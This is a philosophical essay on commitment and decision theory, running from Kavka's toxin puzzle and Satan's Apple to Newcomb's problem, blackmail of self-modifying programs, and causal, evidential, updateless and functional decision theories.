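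Bad luck causes a similar problem for assurances. In the variant for which he gives figures, mutual help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer whose crops ripen first, and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0. She expects 6.4 from promising to help and keeping her word whatever happens, compared with 5 from harvesting alone. But if she is unlucky, keeping her word will leave her with 0, so under the test she should break it. The only promise she can make, therefore, is to help if she is lucky. Her neighbour expects 0.8 × 10, or 8, from that promise but gets 9 by not helping, so he refuses.

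The same difficulty would arise in the toxin puzzle if the scanner were imperfect. Suppose it misses one intention in ten. A woman who would drink whether or not she is paid expects 0.9 × 100 − 10, or 80. But if she is not paid, drinking would leave her at −10, when she could have had 0 by never getting involved. By Gauthier's test, she would then not drink. So she could intend to drink only if she is paid, and that conditional intention might not satisfy the billionaire.

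Gauthier responds by applying the test to policies as well as to single commitments. If a firm loses money by retaliating against one rival's price cut but is still better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliation, it is rational for the firm to retaliate. But no policy can justify an "apocalyptic" threat, because carrying it out would harm the agent more than the whole policy could benefit it. Gauthier and Kavka both conclude, for different reasons, that a rational agent cannot sincerely threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it.

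### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice also supports drinking the toxin. McClennen argues that an agent should choose the best plan it can carry out and then follow it, whereas the standard theory treats each later choice as if the decision tree began there. Otherwise, he says, the agent predictably does worse by its own standards, as the sophisticated chooser did in the earlier tree. In the toxin puzzle, nobody can adopt the plan of intending to drink and then not drinking, so the best available plan is to intend to drink and then drink, for a payoff of 90.

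According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), strong resolution of this kind seems to leave too little room for the agent when it acts, and the agent resembles a machine locked into a plan. A defender can answer that the resolute agent still checks whether it is in the situation it planned for, and that the plan's quality is itself a reason to follow it.

Carrying out a failed threat is harder to defend. Gauthier once held that if making a threat was rational, and nothing unforeseen has happened except its failure, then carrying it out is rational too. He later rejected this view because the agent, which believed that threatening was its best course of action, now knows that it was not. If the agent carries out the threat anyway, it knowingly acts against its own aim.

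A resolute chooser could reply that anyone whose gamble fails learns something similar, and that an agent willing to carry out its plans has better prospects at the start. Farmers who keep their word average 6.4, although the unlucky ones get 0, while those who would break their word get 5. Gauthier accepts that his test does not secure these gains. He concludes that no way of choosing can ensure that an agent does best as judged from every point in time, because the agent's expectations change as it learns how things turn out.

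### Bratman's no-regret condition

Bratman's theory gives intentions weight without recommending that the agent drink the toxin. According to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thinks resolute choice is too restrictive because it doesn't let people respond to a new ranking of their options. Sophisticated choice has the opposite problem, because it can't explain why someone should sometimes stick to an intention despite a new ranking. Bratman instead proposes a no-regret condition in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. MIT OpenCourseWare summarises it as requiring that, at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it.

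Someone who resolves to have one drink and go home usually meets this condition, because in the morning she will be glad if she left and sorry if she stayed. The woman with the toxin does not meet it, because by the next evening she would have no reason to be glad that she had drunk it, since the money was already hers, and she would hardly regret having kept both her health and the money. So she should not drink it. Because she can see this tonight, she can't form the intention to drink and doesn't get the money.

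A follower of Gauthier could object to Bratman that the woman should look back on the whole plan, including a real willingness to drink, and that she would be glad to have had it because it was worth 90 to her. Bratman can answer that tomorrow afternoon she can choose only whether to drink, not the whole plan.

Even in cases of temptation, the no-regret condition works only when the change in preferences is temporary. If a saver permanently becomes a contented spendthrift, he won't regret spending the money, and the condition gives him no reason to keep to his savings plan. His earlier self would still need a locked account to protect the savings.

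### Can a decision create a reason?

Gauthier's and McClennen's views imply that deciding to do something can give an agent a reason to do it. Critics call this bootstrapping. If it were generally possible, people could give themselves reasons to do foolish things just by deciding to do them. Verbeek examines two explanations of why decisions matter that don't allow bootstrapping.

The philosopher John Broome thinks that a decision creates a requirement but no new reason. Once someone has decided to go home, she must either go home or reconsider. This seems right, but the woman with the toxin can meet the requirement by reconsidering. Govert den Hartogh compares an earlier decision to a doctor's advice, which we follow because the doctor is better placed to judge. That gives the woman no reason to drink either, because she is no better placed to judge the night before than she will be the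 next day.

Verbeek thinks some decisions create reasons. His example is a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. If it lands tails, fairness requires her to give it to Jane, although she could just as well have assigned heads to Jane and tails to Peter. Broome replies that her reason to give it to Jane comes from the fact that Peter would have received it on heads. Verbeek answers that this is true only because of her decision.

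Verbeek's answer is convincing, but his example depends on fairness, which makes it important for the agent to follow whichever assignment she chose. The woman with the toxin has nothing similar at stake, so her decision alone would have to give her a reason to do something harmful.

Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises Bratman and defends a different source of stability. He argues that someone who forms an intention makes it rational to follow through, even if she would drop the intention on reconsidering it, because she expects to be swept along by the story she has begun about herself. This may describe many ordinary decisions, but it does not fit Kavka's puzzle, in which the agent expects to deliberate afresh.

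### Parfit's separation of disposition and act

Parfit would agree that the woman has good reason to become someone who drinks. But, as with the drug in the armed robbery, he would think it rational to acquire the disposition and irrational to act on it. The argument has three steps:

1. The disposition to drink is worth 90 to her, so acquiring it is rational if she can.
2. Once the money is in her account, she has already received that benefit, and drinking adds nothing to it.
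3. An act is rational only if the reasons for it at the time are strong enough, so drinking is irrational.

Gauthier discusses an objector with this view, who he says "might be" Parfit. The objector compares acts with beliefs. A false belief may be useful, and someone might even have good reason to acquire it, but it is still false. Similarly, the objector argues, an act is not rational just because a useful disposition produced it.

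Gauthier rejects the comparison. Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how we form them. He thinks acts have no comparable standard apart from the agent's aim, and that a way of deliberating should be judged by how well it serves that aim. He also thinks it is a mistake to accept a theory on which rational deliberation defeats its own purpose when another theory avoids this. He points out that the objector should advise people to adopt a way of thinking that the objector calls irrational and Gauthier calls rational.

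So the two sides could agree about which character to have, but their disagreement about the act is more than verbal. Suppose the woman forms the intention, passes the scan, and wakes up able to reconsider. Gauthier thinks she should drink, which would leave her with 90, while Parfit thinks she should not, which would leave her with 100.

Parfit's position seems stronger on this question. The success of people who accept Gauthier's theory shows that believing it is useful, and Parfit can recommend believing it without granting that it is true. But his position gives an agent no way to get the million if the agent cannot change itself and sees that the theory is false.

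| View | Drink once paid? | Payoff in the toxin puzzle | Carry out an apocalyptic threat that has failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavka | No | 0 | No |
| Gauthier | Yes | 90 | No |
| Resolute choice | Yes | 90 | Yes, if threatening was the best plan beforehand |
| Bratman | No | 0 | No |
| Parfit | No, though an agent that has changed itself may do so | 90 if it can change itself and then drinks, otherwise 0 | No, though an agent that has changed itself may do so |

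### Satan's Apple

In the toxin puzzle, someone else reacts to what the agent intends. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case in which no one reacts to the agent's intentions. The agent, Eve, still needs to bind herself, even though her preferences never change and she reasons perfectly well.

Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, Eve values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10.

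Eve considers the first piece. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra apple. If she is going to take only finitely many others, one more will not get her expelled. Either way, she gains 1/2 by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all. The whole apple is worth 1 and expulsion is worth −10, so she ends up with −9. She would have had 0 by refusing every piece and 31/32 by taking only the first five.

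The earlier result that an agent with stable preferences never gains by giving up options relies on the assumption that there is a best option. Eve has no best option, because taking any finite number of pieces is worse than taking one more. She also can't reason backwards. If there were ten pieces and she would be expelled for taking more than five, she would see that the sixth would get her expelled and refuse it. With infinitely many pieces, no single piece gets her expelled, and there is no last piece to reason back from.

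Arntzenius and colleagues first suppose that Eve must decide about all the pieces at once. She isn't required to take every piece, and can just pick some large finite number, because no list of pieces is best. They compare her choice to choosing an outfit for a party. If a pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with everything else in the wardrobe, the best outfit must include them, provided there is a best outfit. Similarly, taking the first piece is better than refusing it, whatever else Eve takes, but she would have to choose a list that includes it only if there were a best list.

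If she can bind herself, she is in the same position when she decides one piece at a time. She might commit herself to taking the first million pieces and no more, and a device that did this would be worth almost 10 to her. If she can't bind herself, what she should do depends on how she thinks each choice will influence later ones. If taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

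If her choices have no such influence, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece and be expelled. An ordinary plan to stop after a million pieces won't help, because she will again do better to take the next piece when she reaches it. Even a very strong influence may not be enough. Suppose she has made herself refuse, but each refusal has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failing. Over infinitely many offers, she is practically certain to take infinitely many pieces.

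To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues give Eve infinitely many advisers, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 wants the best for her and knows that he can't affect what the others do. He should therefore recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should do the same for his own piece. Eve follows their advice and is expelled, although no adviser has made a mistake. Under EDT, an adviser who thought the others were like him might refuse to recommend taking his piece, because his refusal would be evidence that they were refusing too. Arntzenius and colleagues follow CDT and reject this reasoning.

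They conclude that Eve is not irrational but lacks the ability to bind herself: "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." They add that people only ever face individual decisions, so someone who makes each one rationally cannot be criticized. Hedden's view supports this conclusion, because he counts only the decisions an agent can make now as its options, and Eve cannot make all of her decisions now.

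### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that if a theory of decision gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. On this principle, Eve's expulsion would not count against standard decision theory, nor would the losses in the baseball case count against EDT. Meacham rejects the principle because of a parallel with mixed acts, in which an agent leaves its choice to a chance device such as a coin.

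The parallel comes from a case by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man must spend tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus. Death, whose predictions are highly reliable, has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. Under CDT, as soon as the man decides on either city, he has reason to believe that Death is there, and the other city looks better.

Some defenders of CDT reply that the man could toss a coin. If Death can't predict how it will land, the man has a 50 per cent chance of surviving and his choice is stable. Meacham answers that this is a different problem. The man originally had two options and almost no chance of survival, and the coin gives him a third option and makes Death a worse predictor. Such a coin would be useful, but a decision theory should still give good advice to people who lack one, just as it should to people who don't know everything.

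Meacham makes the same point about binding. When someone objects that standard decision theory leads Eve to disaster, a supporter of the principle answers that she would be all right if she could bind herself. Meacham replies that this only means she would be all right in some other situation.

A story by Reed Richter shows what the principle would excuse. The man is now halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. He sets off for one city, becomes more confident that Death is there, turns round, and then changes his mind again. If he follows CDT, he wastes four hours this way, even though he can predict that he will. He could avoid this by binding himself to walk to one city, but Meacham thinks his need to do so still counts against CDT.

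Meacham accepts a weaker principle. If *no* decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result would not count against any particular rule. But some rules can avoid Eve's. He constructs one called cohesive decision theory, in which the agent evaluates complete strategies by the beliefs and values it had at the start:

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w)

Here s is a strategy that specifies an act for every possible situation, ic is the agent's initial probability function, and iu is its initial utility function. The agent does whatever the best strategy specifies for its present situation. Where there is no best strategy, as in Eve's case, one that comes close enough will do. If Eve follows this rule, she can take a hundred pieces and stop. Meacham notes that she needs no commitment device, willpower or prior plan. The theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman would *require*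 her to stop if she had planned to.

The obvious objection is that an agent should act on what it believes now. Meacham replies that this begs the question if it just assumes that the reasonable act is the one that maximises present expected utility. He adds that strategies take new information into account, because they specify different acts for agents with different beliefs.

But he admits that cohesive decision theory has odd results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes in. Her best strategy is to go in and not drink, so the theory implies that she should go in. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home, which is surely the better choice for someone with good reason to think she will drink.

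The parallel with mixed acts is a good reason to reject the Binding Principle, since an agent without a device still needs advice, but it does not show that Eve should stop. If her other choices stay the same, she loses a little of the apple by refusing the next piece and gains nothing. The woman who drinks the toxin after being paid also takes a loss for no further gain, though a much larger one. Someone who agrees with Kavka that she should not drink therefore has reason to accept that Eve should keep taking pieces, and to regret that Eve had no way to bind herself.

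Bratman's condition may distinguish the two cases. The woman who keeps both the money and her health has nothing to regret, whereas Eve will regret abandoning her plan if she ends up taking every piece. But she would not regret taking one extra piece and then stopping. The condition therefore supports her plan only if she expects that taking one extra piece will lead her to take them all, and in the version that troubled Arntzenius and colleagues, her choices do not influence one another in this way.

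## Would an agent that could rewrite its decision rule keep the one it has?

The woman with the toxin and Eve both needed a way to bind themselves and had none. A program that can edit its own code can bind itself by replacing the rule that will determine its later choices. If it follows CDT or EDT, it will sometimes have reason to do so, and Newcomb's problem is the usual example.

### Newcomb's problem

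The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. In the usual version, a transparent box always holds $1,000 and an opaque box may hold $1 million.

| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let q be the probability that she predicts correctly, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, the two acts are worth:

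- only the opaque box: 1,000,000q
- both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000

Taking one box is better if q is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $800,000 on average and taking both is worth $201,000.

Under CDT, taking both is better by $1,000 however accurate she is.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, illustrates the appeal of taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque one. Whatever she saw, she would tell the agent to take both. He reports that in a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31 per cent favoured two boxes, 21 per cent favoured one, and most of the others answered "other".

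Carlsmith favours taking one box, mainly because of a different case, in which someone copies a deterministic program and gives both copies the same inputs. Each copy can either send the other a million dollars or take $1,000, and each cares only about its own money. Under CDT, each takes the $1,000, since its choice has no effect on the other copy. But the copies must make the same choice, so either both get a million dollars or both get $1,000. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the $1,000. He thinks an agent should consider what its choice logically implies about the other copy's choice, even though it does not cause that choice.

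### Rewriting before and after the prediction

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that the predictor will examine its code on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes the rewrite it would prefer to its present code. The new rule is the same as the old one, except that it takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. A rewrite on Monday affects what the predictor finds on Tuesday, so it counts as a cause of what she puts in the box. If the agent rewrites itself, it expects 1,000,000q. If it does not, it will take both boxes and expects 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000. It therefore gains

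1,000,000(2q − 1) − 1,000

The rewrite is worth $979,000 if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, $599,000 at 80 per cent, and nothing at 50.05 per cent. Under EDT, taking one box on Wednesday has the same advantage over taking both at each level of accuracy.

If the agent's first chance to rewrite itself comes on Wednesday, the box is already full or empty, so becoming a one-boxer would lose the agent $1,000 and gain it nothing. It leaves itself unchanged, although its preferences and its opinion of the predictor are the same as on Monday.

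Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show the same reversal in a Prisoner's Dilemma between a program and its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a CDT program rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, its copy will cooperate too, so it gets 2 instead of 1. After it is copied, each program takes the other's choice as given. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Neither rewrites itself to cooperate, so both defect and get 1.

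They conclude that at any time t, CDT favours rewriting oneself to do, from then on, whatever would have had the best effects as judged at t. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay explains this rule's informal name, "son-of-CDT". The rule does well in problems that begin after the rewrite but badly in those that began before it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined the agent on Sunday and the agent rewrote itself on Monday. The agent will still take both boxes on Wednesday, even if the predictor correctly foresaw on Sunday everything the agent would do on Monday.

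This is hardly a practical problem for people, because most were never studied closely enough for anyone to predict such choices. It is more of a problem for a program, because anyone with a copy of its original code can use that code to make predictions, however many times the program has since rewritten itself.

### Three kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case they call counterfactual blackmail. A program has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher can perfectly predict the behavior of any program whose source code he has. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the program at least $150 million each. If he releases the virus, the program can stop it only by sending him $100 million within a day. He is cautious, and will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay.

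Once the researcher has released the virus, a CDT program loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The researcher knows this from its code, so he releases the virus. He would never have threatened a program that was going to refuse. If the CDT program can rewrite itself before he reads its code, it will make itself refuse, which saves it up to $100 million.

In retro-blackmail, the program gets a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher has obtained its original code but before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows about this chance and uses the code to work out whether the program will take it. The table shows the program's payoffs in millions of dollars.

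| | He expects it to refuse | He expects it to pay |
|---|---|---|
| It rewrites itself to refuse | 0 | −150 |
| It stays as it is | 0 | −100 |

By CDT's standards, the program's choice of row has no influence on the column, because the researcher is studying old code that the program can no longer change. Rewriting itself gains nothing in the first column and loses $50 million in the second. So the program doesn't rewrite itself, the researcher foresees this, and the program pays him $100 million. If the program were certain that he expected it to pay, it would even give up almost $50 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it.

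The researcher, however, is predicting whether this program will rewrite itself. If he predicts perfectly, only two cells of the table can occur: the program rewrites itself and loses nothing, or it stays as it is and loses $100 million. If he is right with probability q and acts on his prediction, a program that rewrites itself loses an average of 150(1 − q) million, and one that does not loses 100q million. Programs that rewrite themselves therefore do better on average if q is above 0.6.

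Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would not repair itself even if it had full control of its code. It would get better at bringing about the best effects from now on, but it would have no reason to aim at anything else. That seems right, and it matters for anyone who hopes to build a program with a rough decision rule and let the program find a better one.

The third case, evidential blackmail, is aimed at EDT. The program owns shares in a company whose chief executive may be involved in a scandal. It gives the scandal a probability of 0.4 per cent and would lose $150 million if there were one. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay him $100 million if he asked. He asks only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. His message explains this procedure to the program.

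When an EDT program gets the message, it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does not affect whether there is a scandal. It gets the message 99.6 per cent of the time. Its expected loss, including the scandals it cannot prevent, is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or $100.2 million. A program that refuses has an expected loss of only 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million.

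Soares and Fallenstein assert, without working it out, that EDT is unstable under self-modification in much the same way as CDT. The figures for evidential blackmail support this claim. Before any message arrives, deciding to become a refuser is no evidence of a scandal, so an EDT program would pay up to $99.6 million to rewrite itself as one.

Yudkowsky gives a milder example. Experimenters assign people one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with a million dollars, paid later. The other creates a desire for vanilla and comes with nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In the past, 90 per cent of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before drinking, it would rather commit itself to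 eating vanilla, which adds $1,000 whichever soda it gets.

Defenders of EDT can reply to the ice cream case that an agent that notices the desire, or knows its rule would lead it to chocolate after either soda, learns nothing more about the soda from its own choice. This reply does not help with evidential blackmail, where a prediction of the choice, rather than a hidden influence on it, makes the choice evidence.

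### Rules that recommend themselves

Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a rule to that choice. He called a rule self-recommending if it then picks itself. Meacham makes this precise by using the rule, with an agent's probabilities and utilities, to score every complete strategy the agent might follow. The rule is self-recommending for that agent if the strategies of someone who obeys it are among the highest-scoring.

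A rule can fail this test because of a problem with the agent rather than the rule. Meacham sets aside agents that expect to update their beliefs wrongly (such as the one that will forget how a coin landed), agents whose values will change, and agents that may not stick to the rule. For example, someone who cares about everyone's happiness but expects to care only about money later has reason to prefer a strategy of promoting happiness throughout. She would have the same reason to guard against her later values whatever rule she followed.

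CDT and EDT both fail even for agents without these problems. CDT fails in Satan's Apple, where a strategy of stopping after a hundred pieces scores far higher than taking them all. EDT fails in Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent takes both boxes whatever they contain, so the predictor nearly always leaves it with only $1,000. By EDT's own scoring, a strategy of taking only the box that might hold $1 million, even when it is empty, is worth nearly $1 million.

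Another kind of failure is also excusable. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill a parent's child unless the parent chooses between two boxes alphabetically, without thinking about the consequences. Anyone who cared about the child would switch to choosing alphabetically if they could, but this does not make it a better way to decide. In a similar example from Carlsmith, someone offers millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio.

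Yudkowsky's solution is to count a failure against a rule only in problems where everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff, however they reached that decision. This excludes the alphabetical boxes but, he argues, not Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take.

This restriction rules out bribes for thinking in a particular way, but a supporter of CDT can still object that in Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction, not on the decision. Two agents who take both boxes will get different amounts if the predictor is wrong about one of them. Yudkowsky concedes that a causal theorist would distinguish a decision made before the prediction from one made after it, because they have different effects, but he treats them as the same because they lead to the same outcome. So his restriction does not settle whether CDT's failure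 in Newcomb's problem is a fault.

The fact that an agent wants to keep its decision rule doesn't show much in the rule's favor either. Once the prediction in Newcomb's problem has been made, a CDT agent doesn't want to change its rule for that problem, and an agent that valued its own way of thinking above any sum of money would never want to change its rule.

### The benefit of binding without a device

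An agent that pays to become a one-boxer seems to be paying for something it could have for free. Yudkowsky notes that the predictor treats people who decide on the spot to take one box the same as people who bound themselves beforehand. An agent whose decision rule already has it take one box would therefore not need to rewrite that rule.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, generalises this idea. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the agent chooses much as it would under Meacham's cohesive theory, by finding the policy that looked best before it observed anything and then doing what that policy specifies for what it has observed.

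In counterfactual blackmail, a policy of paying loses $100 million, while a policy of refusing loses nothing because the researcher then never releases the virus. An agent that chooses between policies therefore refuses, even if it does see the virus. Soares and Fallenstein compare it to an agent that cannot tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. They add that an agent loses nothing by choosing between policies, because one available policy is to respond to every observation exactly as an ordinary agent would. This is the old point that extra options do no harm, and it concerns what the agent can expect beforehand.

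An agent that could rewrite its decision rule would not choose to refuse every demand. Carlsmith describes a predictor who writes to a homeowner once a year asking for $1,000. If she predicted that he would refuse, she has already put termites in his house. His best policy is to pay, because that costs him $1,000 instead of the $1 million in termite damage. In evidential blackmail the best policy is to refuse, because a policy of paying changes only how often the message comes. EDT favours paying in both cases, and CDT favours refusing in both.

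Choosing between policies doesn't solve retro-blackmail if the agent evaluates them by their causal effects alone, because refusing has no influence on what the researcher concludes from the original code. Updateless decision theory therefore also has the agent ask what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a different result everywhere it runs, including in the researcher's prediction. Under this evaluation, the researcher expects whichever choice the agent makes, whether it pays or refuses.

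Functional decision theory, which Soares and Yudkowsky proposed later, relies on the same idea. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compares the theories by how much of the world an agent changes when it imagines acting differently. Under EDT it changes everything correlated with the act, under CDT only the act and its effects, and under functional decision theory something in between. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent that follows functional decision theory imagines smoking without imagining that it has different genes, so it can smoke if it enjoys smoking. But when it imagines taking one box, it also imagines that a predictor running the same algorithm foresaw this.

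This second part is less developed than the first. A deterministic algorithm has only one possible result for a given input, so to consider any other result, the agent has to reason about what would follow from something mathematically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to do this. It is also unclear which predictions count as running the agent's algorithm. A perfect copy clearly runs it, but a psychologist who guesses from the agent's childhood probably does not, although she might be right just as often.

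### Which agent to be and what to do

A common objection is that these theories show which agent it would be good to be or to build, when the question was what an agent should do. CDT already gives the same answer about which agent to be or to build. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, a programmer who follows CDT and expects counterfactual blackmail should build a program that refuses to pay. She can still hold, as Parfit would, that once the virus is out, the program would do better to pay.

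Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, separates the two questions and notes that they call for different evidence. Someone deciding what to install in a machine can ignore a problem that the machine will never meet, but someone looking for the ideal account of rational choice has to consider it. Barnett is looking for the ideal account and still defends a theory on which agents choose between policies, so in his view the objection does not show that such a theory simply confuses the two questions.

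Soares and Fallenstein also claim to be describing the best *act*. They think a program that defects against its exact copy is making a mistake, not just showing an unfortunate character. Carlsmith agrees about that case, because the argument for cooperating is as good after the copying as before it. He is less sure about Parfit's hitchhiker, who will die in the desert unless a driver predicts that he will pay $10,000 on reaching the city. All sides agree that the hitchhiker should want to be someone who pays, and that he should commit or change himself if he can. Carlsmith suspects that the only remaining dispute is whether to call the payment "rational". But once the hitchhiker reaches the city, he still has to decide whether to pay, and a theory of what to do should help him decide.

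The other main objection is that these theories require acts that plainly leave the agent worse off once it knows the facts. Carlsmith quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should choose the one that brings most. An updateless agent violates this when it sees a million dollars in one transparent box and leaves the $1,000 in the other. It would also carry out some threats that had already failed. In one of Carlsmith's examples, aliens invade only if they predict that the agent will not respond by destroying the world, and the agent destroys it even though they have already invaded.

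His case of counterfactual mugging is less dramatic but harder to explain away. A predictor picks a digit of pi without knowing whether it is odd or even. If the digit is odd, she will ask the agent for $1,000. If it is even, she will pay the agent $1,000,000, provided she predicts that it would have handed over the $1,000 had the digit been odd. With a probability of 0.5 for each, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000, or $499,500. Suppose the digit turns out to be odd and she asks for the money. The agent now knows that it never had any chance of the million, since no digit of pi could have been different.

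Carlsmith does not think these violations are decisive. The same principle underlies the argument for taking both boxes in the ordinary problem, because an agent that knew what was in the opaque box would always do better to take both. Anyone who takes one box when the opaque box is closed already rejects advice they know they would get if they looked. This counts somewhat against taking one box when it is closed and both when it is open, as EDT recommends. Defenders of EDT can reply that looking changes their evidence, and that an agent should act on the evidence it has.

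He is more worried about which earlier point of view the agent should adopt. In the mugging, it has to reason as if it knew about the predictor's offer but not the digit, and there may never have been a time when that was true. If it goes back to childhood, it may choose a policy based on beliefs it has since rejected for good reason. Meacham, whose cohesive theory faces the same question, prefers the probabilities an agent ought to have without any evidence to those it happened to start with. That choice is less arbitrary, but philosophers disagree about whether there is only one such set. Until the theory specifies a point of view, it does not determine whether the agent should hand over the $1,000.

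### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers tend to leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with $1,000. The "why ain'cha rich?" argument is that this foreseeable difference casts doubt on the rationality of two-boxing. Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". The two groups also have different opportunities. One-boxers nearly always choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers nearly always choose between nothing and $1,000. Two-boxers always take the larger sum available to them, which one-boxers never do.

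Meacham finds the first reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. A better reply is that EDT also makes people poor in some cases, so its supporters cannot use wealth as an argument for it. For example, an EDT agent gets $1,000 when both boxes are transparent, and it loses money betting on the Yankees and the Red Sox.

That reply fails if one accepts the Binding Principle, which excuses bad results that affect only agents unable to bind themselves. It excuses EDT's losses on baseball, and also its loss with the transparent boxes, because an EDT agent that could bind itself would commit to one box before seeing inside. It does not excuse CDT's losses to a predictor who acted before the agent was born, so the argument from wealth favours EDT again. It also does not excuse CDT's loss in retro-blackmail, because the CDT program could bind itself but declines to. Without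 the principle, which Meacham rejects, the argument favours neither theory.

The argument might seem to favour updateless theories instead, because their followers get the million whether the boxes are open or closed. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, welcomes this sort of conclusion. He holds that rational choices are those that reliably lead to success given what the agent believes, so an agent should follow the plan that was best at the beginning. But counterfactual mugging is a difficult case for anyone who judges a rule by how much money its followers make. The digit is the same for everybody, so if it is odd, everyone who pays loses $1,000 and none of them gets a million. They come out ahead only over many such offers with different digits. How rich a rule makes its followers therefore depends on which cases one counts, and a CDT agent that has already seen the digit will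 count only its own case.

### Betting on the predictor

Supporters of CDT often defend taking both boxes on the principle that you should never choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar principle for sequences of choices, and that CDT violates the second. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* describes Ahmed's example, Newcomb Insurance, and replies to it.

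The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The predictor is almost always right. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether she predicted its choice correctly. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
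|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A CDT agent knows that it will bet on the predictor being right, since she nearly always is. If it expects that she predicted one box, it does better by taking one, which gives it $125 instead of $25. If it expects that she predicted both, it does better by taking both, which wins it $25 instead of losing it $75. So it ends up in the first row or the third. But whatever she predicted, the fourth row is better than the first, and the second is better than the third. The agent therefore knows in advance that, whichever of these rows it ends up in, a particular other sequence would have left it better off. Ahmed concludes that the original principle has lost its support. EDT avoids the problem here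 because it ranks the first row highest both beforehand and at each step.

Schwarz answers that an agent can control only its present choice, and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma also know that they would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. The original principle is that an agent should make the most of the situation it is in, and this does not support a principle about choices it cannot yet make.

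Schwarz admits that it is strange for it to matter whether the agent makes the two choices together or one after the other, since its aims do not change between them and it learns nothing relevant. But on the version of CDT he prefers, it does matter. If the agent makes the choices separately, it takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and expects about $125. If it could settle both at once, no fixed plan would be stable, because as soon as it leaned towards one plan it would have reason to think another was better. It would remain undecided and expect only $75. So the ability to settle everything in advance would have saved Eve, but it would lower this agent's expected payoff by about $50.

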